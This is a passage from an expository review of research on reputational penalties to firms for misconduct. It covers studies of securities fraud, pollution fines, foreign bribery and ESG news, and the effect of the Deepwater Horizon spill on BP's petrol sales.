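The lost sales alone cost 7.6 times as much as the fines and settlements combined. The losses are this large because they include profits lost in later years.

Johnson and colleagues also compared these losses with estimates from share prices and found that the reputational losses in event studies reflected actual falls in revenue. This is good evidence that the remainder includes lost business. They concluded that customers were reacting to the company's damaged reputation, and not just to bad news about its finances that came out at the same time.

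Their finding is also a problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which customers care only about how a firm treats customers. Securities fraud cheats shareholders, and the large customers had received the goods they paid for, so under this version they had no reason to leave. They may have worried that the supplier would go bankrupt and stop delivering. Or they may have concluded that managers who lie to shareholders would also lie to customers, as the character account in Iacobucci's work suggests.

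Whether the victim is a counterparty or an outsider may be a rough proxy for whether the misconduct gives the firm's trading partners a reason to worry about their own dealings with it. False accounts usually give them one, while a late trade report usually doesn't. Some harms to outsiders might also worry them, if they showed that managers were reckless or dishonest.

Replacing a supplier can be expensive for the customer. The large customers' share prices fell when the lawsuits were filed and when the news that prompted them came out. Investors apparently expected these customers to suffer from having an unreliable supplier, having to replace it, or both.

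Small customers may react less to fraud than large ones. *The economic consequences of financial fraud* (Xin, Zhou and Hu, 2018) found that fraud by Chinese companies did major damage to their sales, but that their business with small customers did not decline significantly. A large buyer can afford to investigate its suppliers and has more to lose if one fails. Someone buying a single appliance may never hear that the manufacturer misled its shareholders.

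### Ordinary lawsuits and captive customers

All of these studies cover misconduct serious enough to attract a regulator, a prosecutor or a class action. Most disputes between companies and their customers are less serious. Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), in *How Much Do Corporate Defendants Really Lose?*, used a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier researchers had. Armour and colleagues suggest this is because the sample included less egregious cases, with no class action or regulator involved.

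That explanation is plausible, and it limits how far the larger estimates apply. If one dispute in ten were bad enough to cost a company 2.3 percent of its value and the other nine cost it nothing, the average loss would be only 0.23 percent. Harming a customer damages a firm's reputation only if the harm is bad enough, and public enough, to change what other customers expect.

To penalise a firm, customers also need other suppliers they can switch to. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, studied companies that had defrauded the US government on military contracts. The leading defence contractors kept their business, although the theory would seem to predict a heavy penalty because the government was both the customer and the victim.

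A government can't easily stop buying from one of the very few companies that can build fighter aircraft or submarines. It may object strongly to the fraud and still sign the next contract, because going without the weapons would be worse. The paper's title suggests another explanation: large contractors have influence over the officials who decide. Either way, a supplier that cheats a customer with no alternative may lose little beyond the fine.

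## Do polluting firms lose more than the fines and clean-up costs?

On average, polluting firms probably don't lose much more than the fines and clean-up costs. In the United States, share prices tend to fall when news of an environmental violation comes out, but the loss in market value is only about as large as the amount the firm eventually has to pay by law. Research on pollution covers many more cases of harm to outsiders than the 14 in the British study, and the harm is often serious. This research could still have missed a modest reputational penalty, or a large one at a few firms.

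### A fall in price that the law explains

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) collected 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. They measured each firm's abnormal return over two days around the first press report, and had figures for the legal penalties for 148 of the violations. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, which has the same title, shares fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the first report was an allegation and 1.58 percent when it announced formal charges.

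The legal costs were large enough to explain falls of this size. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleanup or compliance was $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars. A 1.6 percent fall in the market value of a $5 billion firm is a loss of $80 million. If investors expect the firm to pay a $10 million fine and $70 million for cleanup, none of that loss reflects lost trust.

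Legal penalties averaged 2.26 percent of a firm's market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62 percent. The loss was probably smaller than the penalties because newspapers first reported many of the cases when they were settled, by which time investors already knew about them, and not because polluting improved the firms' reputations. Without those cases, the reputational part is about 20.5 percent of the loss in share value, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If these firms lost about 1.6 percent of their value, the reputational part is about 0.3 percent of their value. By comparison, British firms that had harmed customers or investors lost 2.31 percent.

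Firms that went on to pay larger fines or damages also lost more value when the news broke. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that legal penalties, rather than reputational losses, discipline polluters. The pattern fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Losses did not rise with clean-up costs, even though these averaged seven times the fine and should have worried investors more. Worse conduct may also lead to both higher fines and a greater loss of trust, which could produce the same pattern.

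### What the law takes

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier working paper, gives more detail on the penalties. It covers 283 violations that *The Wall Street Journal* reported between 1980 and 1991. In one, a Kerr-McGee storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma. In another, New Jersey ordered PPG Industries to spend $31.5 million cleaning up around a former chromium plant.

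All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Type of pollution | Fines and damages: average | Median | Cases | Clean-up and compliance: average | Median | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air | 28.10 | 0.60 | 21 | 77.77 | 8.00 | 9 |
| Surface water | 1.45 | 0.55 | 22 | 13.97 | 1.25 | 12 |
| Drinking water | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 38.53 | 2.90 | 3 |
| Contaminated sites | 3.36 | 1.73 | 20 | 75.71 | 11.00 | 24 |
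| More than one of these | 12.30 | 12.30 | 2 | 99.38 | 103.75 | 4 |
| Other | 1.05 | 0.45 | 11 | 33.48 | 0.33 | 3 |
| All | 9.43 | 0.60 | 77 | 59.97 | 8.00 | 55 |

Three cases account for three-quarters of all the fines and damages. They are Union Carbide's $350 million settlement over the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, a $112 million penalty against LTV for failing to install pollution controls, and Monsanto's $81.9 million settlement over the herbicide Agent Orange. Without these cases, the average payment for air pollution drops from $28.1 million to about $2.6 million. Complying with the law can cost far more than the fine. Ohio Edison paid $1.55 million in 1981 over emissions from its coal-burning power plants and agreed to spend an estimated $367 million to bring the plants into compliance.

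Larger firms did not pay significantly larger penalties. The same penalty takes a smaller share of a large firm's value, and larger firms' share prices did fall by smaller percentages.

The paper's test for a reputational penalty includes only 35 of the 140 firms whose cases began with an allegation or a charge, because the others had no known final penalty. The 35 firms' shares fell by an average of 1.55 percent, and their penalties averaged 1.70 percent of their value. The two figures are close, but the reported test statistic is also compatible with a reputational loss of up to about 1.7 percent, as large as the legal penalties.

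A larger comparison adds firms for which the newspaper gave only a possible penalty, and leaves out five whose actual or possible penalties far exceeded the firm's value. In the remaining 72 cases, penalties averaged 2.85 percent of the firm's value, and share prices fell by an average of 2.05 percent. The possible penalties probably overstate what firms ended up paying, which would hide some reputational loss.

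The cases also allow a weak test of whether misconduct reveals a firm's character. If it does, losses should be larger when managers break the law deliberately. Nineteen of the 283 cases were criminal. In one, prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving the Environmental Protection Agency false data about how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a river. Share prices did not fall significantly more in criminal cases than in others, after allowing for the size of the penalty and other differences. They did fall more when firms had to recall products, such as 62,000 American Motors cars that broke clean-air rules. But a recall costs the firm money directly and inconveniences customers, so the harm does not fall only on outsiders.

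### Power companies and oil firms

Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, looked for events that would cause ill will without making the firm's products worse or breaking its commitments to workers and suppliers. They found 73 reports of environmental harm by electric power companies and oil firms between 1970 and 1992. Overall, the stock market did not react significantly. They conclude that firms are punished only for actions that harm customers or suppliers.

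Their result also helps to answer the doubt that the large remainders in studies of fraud come from costs the residual method failed to subtract, or from some flaw in event studies. Either problem should have produced similar remainders after these environmental events, but none appeared.

The power companies are a poor test of whether customers punish pollution, though, because most American power companies were then local monopolies. Their customers, like the US government with its defence contractors, could not switch suppliers. The oil firms are a better test because drivers can easily choose another petrol station.

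### The same test on newer cases

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the 2005 study on its original period and then on more recent violations. No ready-made data existed for the later period. In *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs*, Wehrly describes searching major newspapers from January 2000 onwards with three student assistants. By 2016, they had found several hundred reports about more than 100 companies.

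Brady and colleagues confirmed that, in the original period, share prices fell and the reputational penalty was statistically insignificant. In the newer cases, share prices fell by less, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant. The average legal penalty was larger than before, but smaller relative to the firms' market value.

*Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Brady, 2018) suggests that share prices fell by less because investors had started paying more attention to firms' environmental records and were less surprised by new violations. A simpler explanation is that legal penalties shrank relative to firm value. If the average penalty rises from $100 million to $150 million while the average firm's value rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, the penalty drops from 2 percent of firm value to 1 percent. Investors who cared only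 about legal costs would then mark the shares down by half as much.

The second result makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. But it is not a fully independent check, because Wehrly worked on both studies and the replication would share any flaws in the original method.

### What an average near zero can hide

Lost trust could have cost a few polluters a great deal without changing the average much. The extreme case in the 1999 paper is Rollins Environmental Services, a waste-disposal company. Its shares fell by 31 percent in two days in 1985, after Louisiana officials announced that one of its sites would close because of problems including air emissions and possible groundwater contamination. Some of that drop must have reflected lost income from the site. But pollution by a waste company, unlike pollution by most manufacturers, also suggests that its service is bad, because customers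 pay it to dispose of waste safely.

In *Does environmental footprint influence the resilience of firms facing environmental penalties?*, Foulon and Marsat (2023) also found differences between firms. After 143 EPA fines between 2006 and 2019, share prices recovered sooner at firms that had a smaller environmental footprint before the fine. This could mean that a good record protects a firm's reputation, or just that cleaner firms faced fewer further costs.

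Missing data on penalties is a more serious problem. The 2005 study had penalty figures for only 31 percent of its cases, and the firms whose penalties are known may have paid more than investors first expected. For example, investors might expect half of ten firms accused of similar violations to pay penalties worth 4 percent of their value. Because they can't tell which firms will pay, they mark all ten down by 2 percent for legal costs and another 1 percent for lost trust. A researcher who studies only the five firms that paid will compare a 3 percent fall with a 4 percent penalty and find no reputational loss.

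The 1999 figures suggest this could have happened. The 35 firms with known penalties lost 1.55 percent when the news broke, slightly less than the average of about 1.77 percent for all 140 accused or charged firms. Investors apparently did not distinguish the firms that would have to pay from the rest. But some of the other firms may have paid penalties that the newspaper never reported, so the size of the bias is unknown.

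Investors might also underestimate legal costs at first, which would hide a reputational loss in the same way. If they did, share prices should fall again as more news comes out. In the 1999 paper, 64 cases had follow-up articles, and share prices fell by an average of 0.37 percent when those articles appeared. That fall was not statistically significant, so it is not clear evidence of a large underestimate.

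Costs that researchers fail to subtract, such as lawyers' fees, make the loss of reputation look larger than it is. Penalties that come years later are also easy to miss. For the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the 1999 paper counts only the damages reported by the end of 1991, although a jury awarded $5.3 billion in 1994 (courts later cut the award). Any later costs that investors expected would be counted as lost reputation.

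Many of the polluters in these studies sell chemicals, metals or paper to other firms. These buyers may have less reason than consumers to leave a polluter, because few members of the public know whom they buy from, though losing them would lower the share price just as losing consumers would. An average that includes many such polluters is therefore weak evidence about a household name.

Some managers seem to worry about consumers even when the victims were not the firm's customers. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, found that firms did more to build their reputations after serious environmental or social misconduct. They aimed these efforts at consumers whatever the violation, and usually did nothing for the people they had harmed. A firm that cared only about people who could take their business elsewhere would do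 the same. The pattern also suggests that managers think pollution could reduce sales, and their efforts may be one reason the average loss is so small.

### Evidence from government records

Newspapers tend to report the biggest cases, so some recent studies have used official records instead. Campa and Muehlenbachs (2022), in *Addressing Environmental Justice through In-Kind Court Settlements*, examined EPA settlements between 1997 and 2017. They found no significant fall in share prices after firms agreed to pay cash penalties, even in the largest quarter of settlements.

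But the average cash penalty was only about $300,000, while the average firm was worth about $20 billion. Even a reputational loss a hundred times the penalty would have been 0.15 percent of the firm's value, which is very hard to detect. Share prices did somewhat better when a firm agreed to fund a local environmental project, such as retrofitting school buses, in place of part of the cash penalty, but the difference was not statistically significant in the full sample.

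In their 2025 conference paper *Environmental Penalties and Green Talk*, De Amicis and Falconieri studied a larger sample of 3,884 announcements of environmental penalties against US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022, and found a small fall.

| Size of penalty | Announcements | Average abnormal return over three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 or more | 3,884 | −0.1%, not significant |
| $30,000 or more | 1,958 | −0.2%, significant |
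| $70,000 or more | 1,280 | −0.2%, weakly significant |

For a firm worth $10 billion, a fall of 0.2 percent is a loss of $20 million, far more than the median environmental penalty of $58,100. But a few enormous penalties raised the average to $6.2 million, and the records often leave out the cost of clean-up work. De Amicis and Falconieri did not subtract legal costs from the loss, so it may or may not include a reputational penalty.

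Their figures only weakly support their further claim that investors react more strongly when the offender has a good environmental record. Shares fell by an average of 0.2 percent for both high-rated and low-rated firms, and the result for high-rated firms was only slightly more statistically significant. Shares fell by 0.4 percent from 2020 onwards and 0.1 percent before then, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

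Evidence from China suggests that investors may treat polluters worse, with longer-term effects. Saadi, Guedhami and colleagues found in *Do environmental penalties matter to corporate innovation?* that environmental penalties raised listed companies' cost of capital and led them to spend less on research. The higher cost of capital could be a reputational penalty or could reflect fear of stricter regulation.

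Some violations may not hurt a firm's share price because investors never hear of them. The accounting researcher Romi found that some companies broke federal rules by not disclosing environmental sanctions, according to the University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions*. Companies that did disclose them suffered in the stock market.

The 2005 finding still holds for the average firm, since none of the newer studies shows a clear loss beyond legal costs. The 2019 replication is the latest of them to test this directly. A typical loss as large as the one firms suffer for cheating customers now looks unlikely, but a loss of a few tenths of a percent is still quite possible.

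### When breaking the law still pays

If reputational damage adds little to the penalty, deterrence depends mainly on fines, which are often too small. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson estimated what companies gained from violating the US Clean Air Act at power plants, refineries and other large industrial sites. Breaking the law was profitable even after the fine in 36 percent of cases, including almost every large violation. Total fines would have had to be four or five times as large to remove the gains.

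Firms that break pollution rules gain mostly by delaying compliance. The mining company ASARCO began violating the rules at an Arizona copper smelter in 2005. A 2015 settlement required it to spend an estimated $150 million to comply, pay a $4.5 million penalty and put $9 million into local projects. It did not fully comply until 2019. Atkinson estimates that the delay benefited the company by about $32.5 million.

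The environmental studies count compliance costs like that $150 million as part of the legal penalty, which is correct for measuring reputational losses. But a law-abiding firm would have spent the money years earlier, so a polluter whose market value falls by the amount of its legal penalty may still have gained from breaking the law.

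## Which studies find that markets do punish harm to outsiders?

Several large event studies find that share prices fall after bad news about how a firm treats the environment or the people living near it. In one of them, shares fell further after such news than after news of harm to customers. But most of these studies measure the whole fall in value, including the fines and clean-up costs that investors expect, so their results could be correct even if polluters suffer no reputational penalty. A 2025 study of analysts' forecasts is harder to reconcile with there being no such penalty, because it finds that analysts mainly expect lower sales after bad environmental and social news.

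### Share prices after environmental news

In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, Flammer (2013) searched *The Wall Street Journal* from 1980 to 2009 for news about how American companies treated the environment. Of the 273 articles in the final sample, 156 reported harm, such as an oil spill or a release of hazardous waste. The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.65 percent over the day before publication and the day of publication. The other 117 articles reported something good, such as a new recycling programme, and shares rose by an average of 0.84 percent. Exxon accounts for 36 of the 156 articles about harm, mostly because of its 1989 oil spill, but excluding the company barely changes the average fall.

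The falls grew over time, averaging 0.42 percent in the 1980s (statistically indistinguishable from zero), 0.66 percent in the 1990s and 1.12 percent in the 2000s. Flammer argues that polluters stand out more as clean behaviour becomes normal, so customers and suppliers are more likely to leave them. But the law also became stricter, so investors who cared only about legal bills would also have marked polluters down more heavily. By a count that Flammer cites, the number of federal environmental laws and amendments rose from about 70 in the early 1980s to about 120 in the early 2000s.

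Flammer lists legal and clean-up costs among the reasons shares might fall but does not subtract them from the loss. The result is therefore compatible with the 2005 study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, in which shares fell more than twice as far and legal costs could explain the whole loss.

It isn't clear that markets have become harsher on polluters in general. Brady and colleagues found that market reactions to breaches of the law became milder over time, perhaps because penalties had shrunk relative to the firms' value. Flammer's sample also includes harm that was legal.

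Other studies find weaker reactions. Capelle-Blancard and Petit (2019), in *Every Little Helps?*, studied about 33,000 news items on the environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct of 100 listed companies between 2002 and 2010. With about 330 items per company, most of the news must have been fairly routine. Negative events reduced a company's value by an average of 0.1 percent. Pyzhov, Glover and Alexeev (2024), in *Public Perception, Identification, and Market Impact of ESG events*, identified events from a large collection of news and social media posts and found that share prices reacted mainly to social and governance matters, and very little to environmental ones.

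Capelle-Blancard and Petit also found that investors responded to media stories but not to disclosures by campaign groups. If investors simply disliked owning companies that hurt people, they should have responded to both. Perhaps they were waiting to see whether the story would reach customers and regulators, or the campaign groups' reports contained little new information.

### Larger losses when the victims were neighbours

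*Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (Krüger, 2015) challenges the theory more directly because it sorts bad news by the group affected. The data came from KLD, a company that rated listed firms on their treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. Krüger measured abnormal returns for 1,542 negative events between 2001 and 2007 over 21 trading days, from ten days before the news to ten days after.

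| Subject of the bad news | Events | Average abnormal return | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities | 83 | −3.33% | −2.30% |
| Environment | 121 | −3.03% | −1.11% |
| Human rights | 61 | +0.17% | +0.01% |
| Products and customers | 737 | −1.22% | −1.15% |
| Employees | 361 | −0.94% | −1.10% |
| Diversity | 179 | −0.84% | −0.46% |

If communities, the environment and human rights are classed as harm to outsiders, and the other three subjects as harm to counterparties, the average loss is about 2.4 percent for harm to outsiders and 1.1 percent for harm to counterparties, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

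The evidence that environmental news causes larger losses than product news is weak. The median losses are no larger, so a few very bad cases must have raised the average. Those cases probably involved smaller companies. Krüger estimates that a company ten times as large as another lost about 3 percentage points less after bad environmental news, and the predicted loss disappears at a market value of around $80 billion. Returns over 21 days are also noisy. Judging roughly from the test statistics, the true average loss after environmental news could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.5 percent, so its gap with product news could easily be chance. The gap between community and product news is borderline statistically significant.

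Krüger did not subtract legal costs either, but did look for signs of them in the wording of KLD's descriptions. Descriptions of negative environmental events contained more legal words than average, which suggests that many involved lawsuits or fines. Krüger concludes that investors react more strongly to news with more legal content, but the detailed results support this only for products and human rights, and only weakly. For environmental and community news, legal wording did not predict a larger fall. This is some evidence that fines don't explain the larger losses, although counting words is a crude way to measure legal risk. For example, one environmental entry reported that a research institute had ranked the food company Archer Daniels Midland tenth among America's worst corporate air polluters. An entry like that may contain no legal words and still make investors think of lawsuits.

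Neighbours can also hurt a company without buying from it. A company that wants to expand a refinery or open a mine usually needs permits, and angry residents can delay or block them. The company then loses future income even if it pays no fine and keeps every customer. Krüger's figures fit this explanation. After bad community news, companies that KLD had credited with good community relations lost about 1.1 percent, while the others lost 4.9 percent. In an event study, the loss from a blocked refinery would look the same as a loss from damaged trust, even though the company's trading partners had no part in it.

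Flammer finds that shares rise after good environmental news, but in Krüger's study they did not move significantly in the 11 days around such news, and over 21 days they fell by 1.37 percent. Investors may have seen some of the projects as a waste of money. Flammer's finding is not secure enough to show that investors or customers reward clean firms.

### What made the losses larger

Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen (2018), in *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?*, studied how the details of a misconduct case affect the fall in a firm's share price. They searched newspapers in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium for corporate misconduct reported between 1995 and 2005, including insider trading, price-fixing, pollution and human rights violations. Shares fell by an average of 1.41 percent over five days. For the 345 cases with complete data, Carberry and colleagues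 tested which features of the first day's coverage predicted larger falls.

- When the press blamed the company as a whole, the loss was about 6 percentage points larger than when it was unclear who was to blame, assuming a board with the average share of independent directors.
- When a formal investigation was under way, the loss was about 5 points larger than when the first report came with the verdict or penalty.
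- Misconduct in the company's home country cost about 3 points more than misconduct abroad.
- A published estimate of the fine, the damages or the size of the fraud added about 3 points.

The number of words newspapers devoted to a case made no difference. Blaming the company had a smaller effect when more of its directors were independent, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once independent directors made up more than about 41 percent of the board.

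Carberry and colleagues think investors react more strongly when the news points to a problem throughout the organisation. This fits the idea that misconduct reveals a firm's character, but expected fines could produce most of the same results, because a company is more likely to be fined when it is itself to blame or is under investigation. Of the 99 cases in which the press gave a precise figure, 54 concerned potential fines.

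The type of misconduct mattered mainly for accounting fraud, where the loss was about 10 percentage points larger than for a mixed group of other offences. Losses for environmental violations, human rights violations and discrimination did not differ significantly from that group. One would expect this pattern if false accounts alarm trading partners and pollution does not. However, the mixed group contained only about a dozen cases and the environmental group fewer than 40, so the comparison could have missed quite large differences.

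### Fines, new rules, lost sales or distaste?

A fall in share price alone can't show what investors are worried about. Stock analysts' forecasts can help identify the worry, because different worries should change different parts of a forecast.

| What investors expect | What should change |
| --- | --- |
| A fine or settlement | Costs in the next year or two |
| Tighter regulation | Costs for many years, and sales if the rules restrict what the firm can sell |
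| Customers leaving | Sales, possibly for many years |
| Other investors avoiding the shares | No forecast, but investors demand a higher return on the same profits |

Krüger, Derrien and colleagues (2025), in *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, found that analysts cut both their short-term and longer-term profit forecasts after negative ESG news. The longer-term cuts were larger than those after other kinds of bad corporate news. Analysts mostly expected lower sales rather than higher costs, and their forecast cuts were large enough to explain most of the firms' loss in value.

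The study also makes it less likely that investors' own tastes explain the loss. If some investors sold the shares on principle, the price would fall without any change in the forecasts. (Under Karpoff's definition, this would be a reputational penalty only to the extent that the company later paid more to raise money.) An earlier version of the study, *How Do ESG Incidents Affect Firm Value?* by Derrien, Krueger and colleagues, reported that lower forecasts explained the entire loss, which would mean that the required return did not change.

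Fines are also a less likely explanation. If lower expected sales account for most of the fall in value, fines can account for little of it. Analysts did not forecast higher costs, but that is weak evidence on its own because they often leave one-off legal costs out of their profit forecasts.

These findings are the best evidence that firms lose future business because of bad conduct of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence that firms lose business by harming outsiders. ESG news can include unsafe products and misleading marketing, and in Krüger's 2015 collection nearly half of the negative events concerned products and customers. If analysts cut sales forecasts sharply after those events and hardly at all after pollution, the average could look just like the one Krüger and colleagues found. Regulation can also reduce sales, by closing a plant or banning a chemical. Restricting the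 analysis to harm that fell only on outsiders would settle much of the dispute.

### Foreign bribery as a test

Foreign bribery is a useful test because most of its victims are outsiders. Two studies of it seem to contradict each other.

Sampath, Gardberg and Rahman (2018), in *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand*, examined listed companies that faced bribery investigations between 1978 and 2010. The companies lost a total of $60.61 billion in market value. After subtracting regulatory penalties and class-action settlements, Sampath and colleagues attributed about 82 cents of each dollar lost, or roughly $50 billion, to reputation. Losses were greater when compromised executives were involved and when the bribery took place in a less corrupt country. Both results fit the character account, because executives' involvement reflects directly on a company's management, and a bribe paid where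 bribes are rare distinguishes the company from its competitors.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, studied enforcement actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. They found that reputational losses were negligible on average and large only for companies also charged with financial fraud. Those companies lost 33.1 percent of their value, while companies that avoided fraud charges lost 2.6 percent, with no significant reputational loss. Direct penalties, including legal fees, fines and monitoring costs, averaged 3.27 percent of firm value. They conclude that the market treats bribery much as it treats environmental violations, with nearly all of the punishment coming from the law.

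A few fraud cases can account for most of a total loss. Suppose ten companies worth $10 billion each are caught paying bribes, and two of them also falsified their accounts. At the average losses above, the eight that only paid bribes would lose $260 million each, or about $2.1 billion together. The two that also deceived their investors would lose $3.31 billion each, or about $6.6 billion together, which is three-quarters of the total. Reputational losses can therefore make up a large share of a total, such as 82 cents in the dollar, even if most of the companies suffer none.

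The 82 cents probably also include the correction of inflated share prices and the loss of contracts that companies had been winning with bribes. *What Determines the Return to Bribery?*, which uses cases from around the world, finds that each additional dollar of bribes is associated with $6 to $9 of additional firm value. Investors might write off much of that value once the bribery had to stop.

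So the loss is no longer large once the cases with fraud charges are excluded. SCJI's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2014), a report on an overlapping set of cases, also found that the loss depended heavily on the specific charge, and that reputational losses could far exceed direct costs when a company faced both bribery and fraud charges. Companies charged with both may also have committed more serious bribery, but if customers and lenders were punishing bribery itself, companies charged only with bribery should have lost significantly more than their legal costs.

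Without a reputational penalty, getting caught often costs a company no more than it gained. Karpoff and colleagues estimate that projects won through bribery at least broke even on average after all penalties. In the worldwide sample, the median company that was caught roughly broke even.

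## Do customers leave a firm that harms other people?

Some customers leave, but usually not many, and not for long. The best-documented case is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Afterwards, sales to one group of drivers at BP's petrol stations in the eastern half of the United States fell by about 4 percent, and the stations charged about a cent a gallon less than they otherwise would have. Those losses were tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars BP paid for the clean-up, fines and damages.

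Experiments, petrol sales and used-car prices show what buyers do more directly than share prices can.

### Paying to spare a stranger

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a small laboratory market where some participants sold goods to others for real money. Sellers could offer two versions of the product that were worth the same to the buyer, but the version that was cheaper to make took money from a third participant who had no part in the sale. For example, the harmless version might cost 10 points more to make, while the harmful one takes 60 points from the third person. Buyers who care only about price and quality, like those in Klein and Leffler's model, would always choose the harmful version if it sold for less.

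Many buyers still bought goods that harmed a stranger. In the Swiss markets, roughly half of the goods sold were harmless, and buyers paid more for them. This changed little when sellers faced more competition or buyers had less information about what they were getting. Buyers became less willing to spare the stranger as the cost of doing so rose. Participants in China traded the harmful version significantly more often than those in Switzerland, although the two groups showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern for others as buyers than when they made a comparable choice on their own.

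These buyers had an unusually clear choice, because each purchase either hurt a particular person or did not. A driver who avoids BP after a spill can't undo the spill and can at most help to punish BP, and only if many other drivers do the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will pay to avoid causing harm than that they will pay to punish a firm for harm it has already done.

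In *Making Up for Harming Others*, an experiment on voluntary compensation, buyers who shared responsibility for a harm paid more when they believed other buyers would also pay. This makes the collective action problem Iacobucci describes harder to solve, because people who expect a boycott to fail have less reason to join it.

### What Deepwater Horizon cost BP

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. More than 200 million gallons of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico, about 20 times as much as the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stock Markets Fail to Punish Firms that Cause Harm* (2022). The oil polluted the beaches and fishing grounds of people who mostly had no dealings with BP, except perhaps buying its petrol occasionally.

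In July 2016, BP (2016) put the total charge for the spill, including legal and clean-up costs, at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax. Marine Technology News reported that a later charge raised the pre-tax total to around $65 billion.

The loss in market value is harder to estimate. BP was worth $114 billion in 2016, more than a third less than before the spill, according to gCaptain's *BP Raises Deepwater Horizon Spill Liability to $61.6 Billion*. That implies an earlier value of at least $171 billion. BP's abnormal loss over the year after the explosion was about 40 percent, or about $68 billion of that earlier value. Subtracting the $44.0 billion after-tax charge leaves about $24 billion.

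That $24 billion can't be called a reputational penalty, because investors in 2010 may have feared a much larger bill than BP eventually paid, or expected the company to lose income from drilling in the Gulf. Using a short window gives an even more implausible result. VoxEU's *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* puts the abnormal loss over one week at about 6 percent, which is about $10 billion of $171 billion. Subtracting the same legal and clean-up costs would give a reputational gain of $34 billion. The one-week loss was small because the market reacted slowly, and the steepest fall came only after April 28, when the authorities declared the spill to be of national significance.

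In *2010 Deepwater Horizon accident did not harm BP's long-term stock market returns* (2022), McGuire and colleagues combined data on similar companies to estimate how BP would have fared without the spill. Compared with this estimate, BP's reputation dropped by 50 percent and remained impaired through 2017, but its longer-term stock returns did not fall significantly. A study of one company could easily miss a real long-term loss. Still, these findings support Karpoff's distinction between being unpopular and losing the trust that brings in business.

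### What drivers did

BP sold petrol under its own name at thousands of American stations, so economists could check whether drivers went elsewhere. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) compared BP stations with stations in postal areas that had no BP outlet, because nearby competitors might have changed their prices when BP lost customers. The data covered 5,526 stations in the East, the Midwest and the Gulf Coast region from January 2009 to December 2010. The study measured prices net of the wholesale cost of petrol.

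The data on sales volume cover only purchases made with one company's fleet card, which businesses and local governments give to their drivers. These drivers may care less than the average motorist about where they fill up, or may have instructions to go to the cheapest station.

| Outcome at BP stations, relative to the comparison stations | Worst month | Average over the five months of the spill | After the spill, to December 2010 |
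| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price, net of wholesale cost | −2.9 cents a gallon (May) | −1.1 cents a gallon | Rebounded |
| Sales to fleet-card holders | −7.5% (June) | −4.2% | Still depressed |

(The paper's abstract gives the 4.2 percent fall as the figure for the first month, but the results section gives it as the five-month average.)

A fall of 2.9 cents is up to 18 percent of a station's usual mark-up, which averaged 16.3 cents a gallon across the industry in 2010. That is a serious loss for a station owner, but it was small for BP as a whole. If 10,000 stations each normally sold 100,000 gallons a month, and all their customers behaved like the fleet-card drivers, lower prices and lost sales would have cost each station about $1,700 a month. The total over five months would have been around $87 million, or 0.2 percent of BP's after-tax charge for the spill. Independent dealers owned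 or leased most of the stations, so much of the loss did not initially fall on BP.

Wang, Lee and Polonsky (2015), in *Egregiousness and Boycott Intensity*, measured the boycott differently, by BP's share of the petrol market. Drivers began to avoid BP only once the spill was severe enough, and the boycott then grew with the official estimate of the daily leak. It was stronger near the Gulf and in places where people cared more about the environment. *Examining the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a summary in Resources by one of the researchers, adds that the study covered 257 counties and that the pattern disappeared quickly once the leak stopped.

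The two studies differ on how quickly buyers returned. Fleet-card sales were still low in late 2010, but the boycott Wang and colleagues measured had faded. Neither study gives much reason to think BP permanently lost many customers.

*A behavioural study of consumer boycott* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2012) also found a small but significant fall in BP's sales in states bordering or close to the Gulf, compared with states farther away. But drivers there might have worked in fishing or tourism, or had family who did, so some may have been protecting their own interests or those of people they knew rather than acting for strangers.

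### What green advertising bought

Between 2000 and 2008, BP spent heavily on a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", which included a new sunburst logo and advertisements about its concern for the environment. In a 2008 survey, 33 percent of respondents considered BP a green brand. The campaign could have made the spill worse for BP if drivers who had believed the advertisements felt cheated, or it could have helped by persuading them that such a careful company must have been unlucky.

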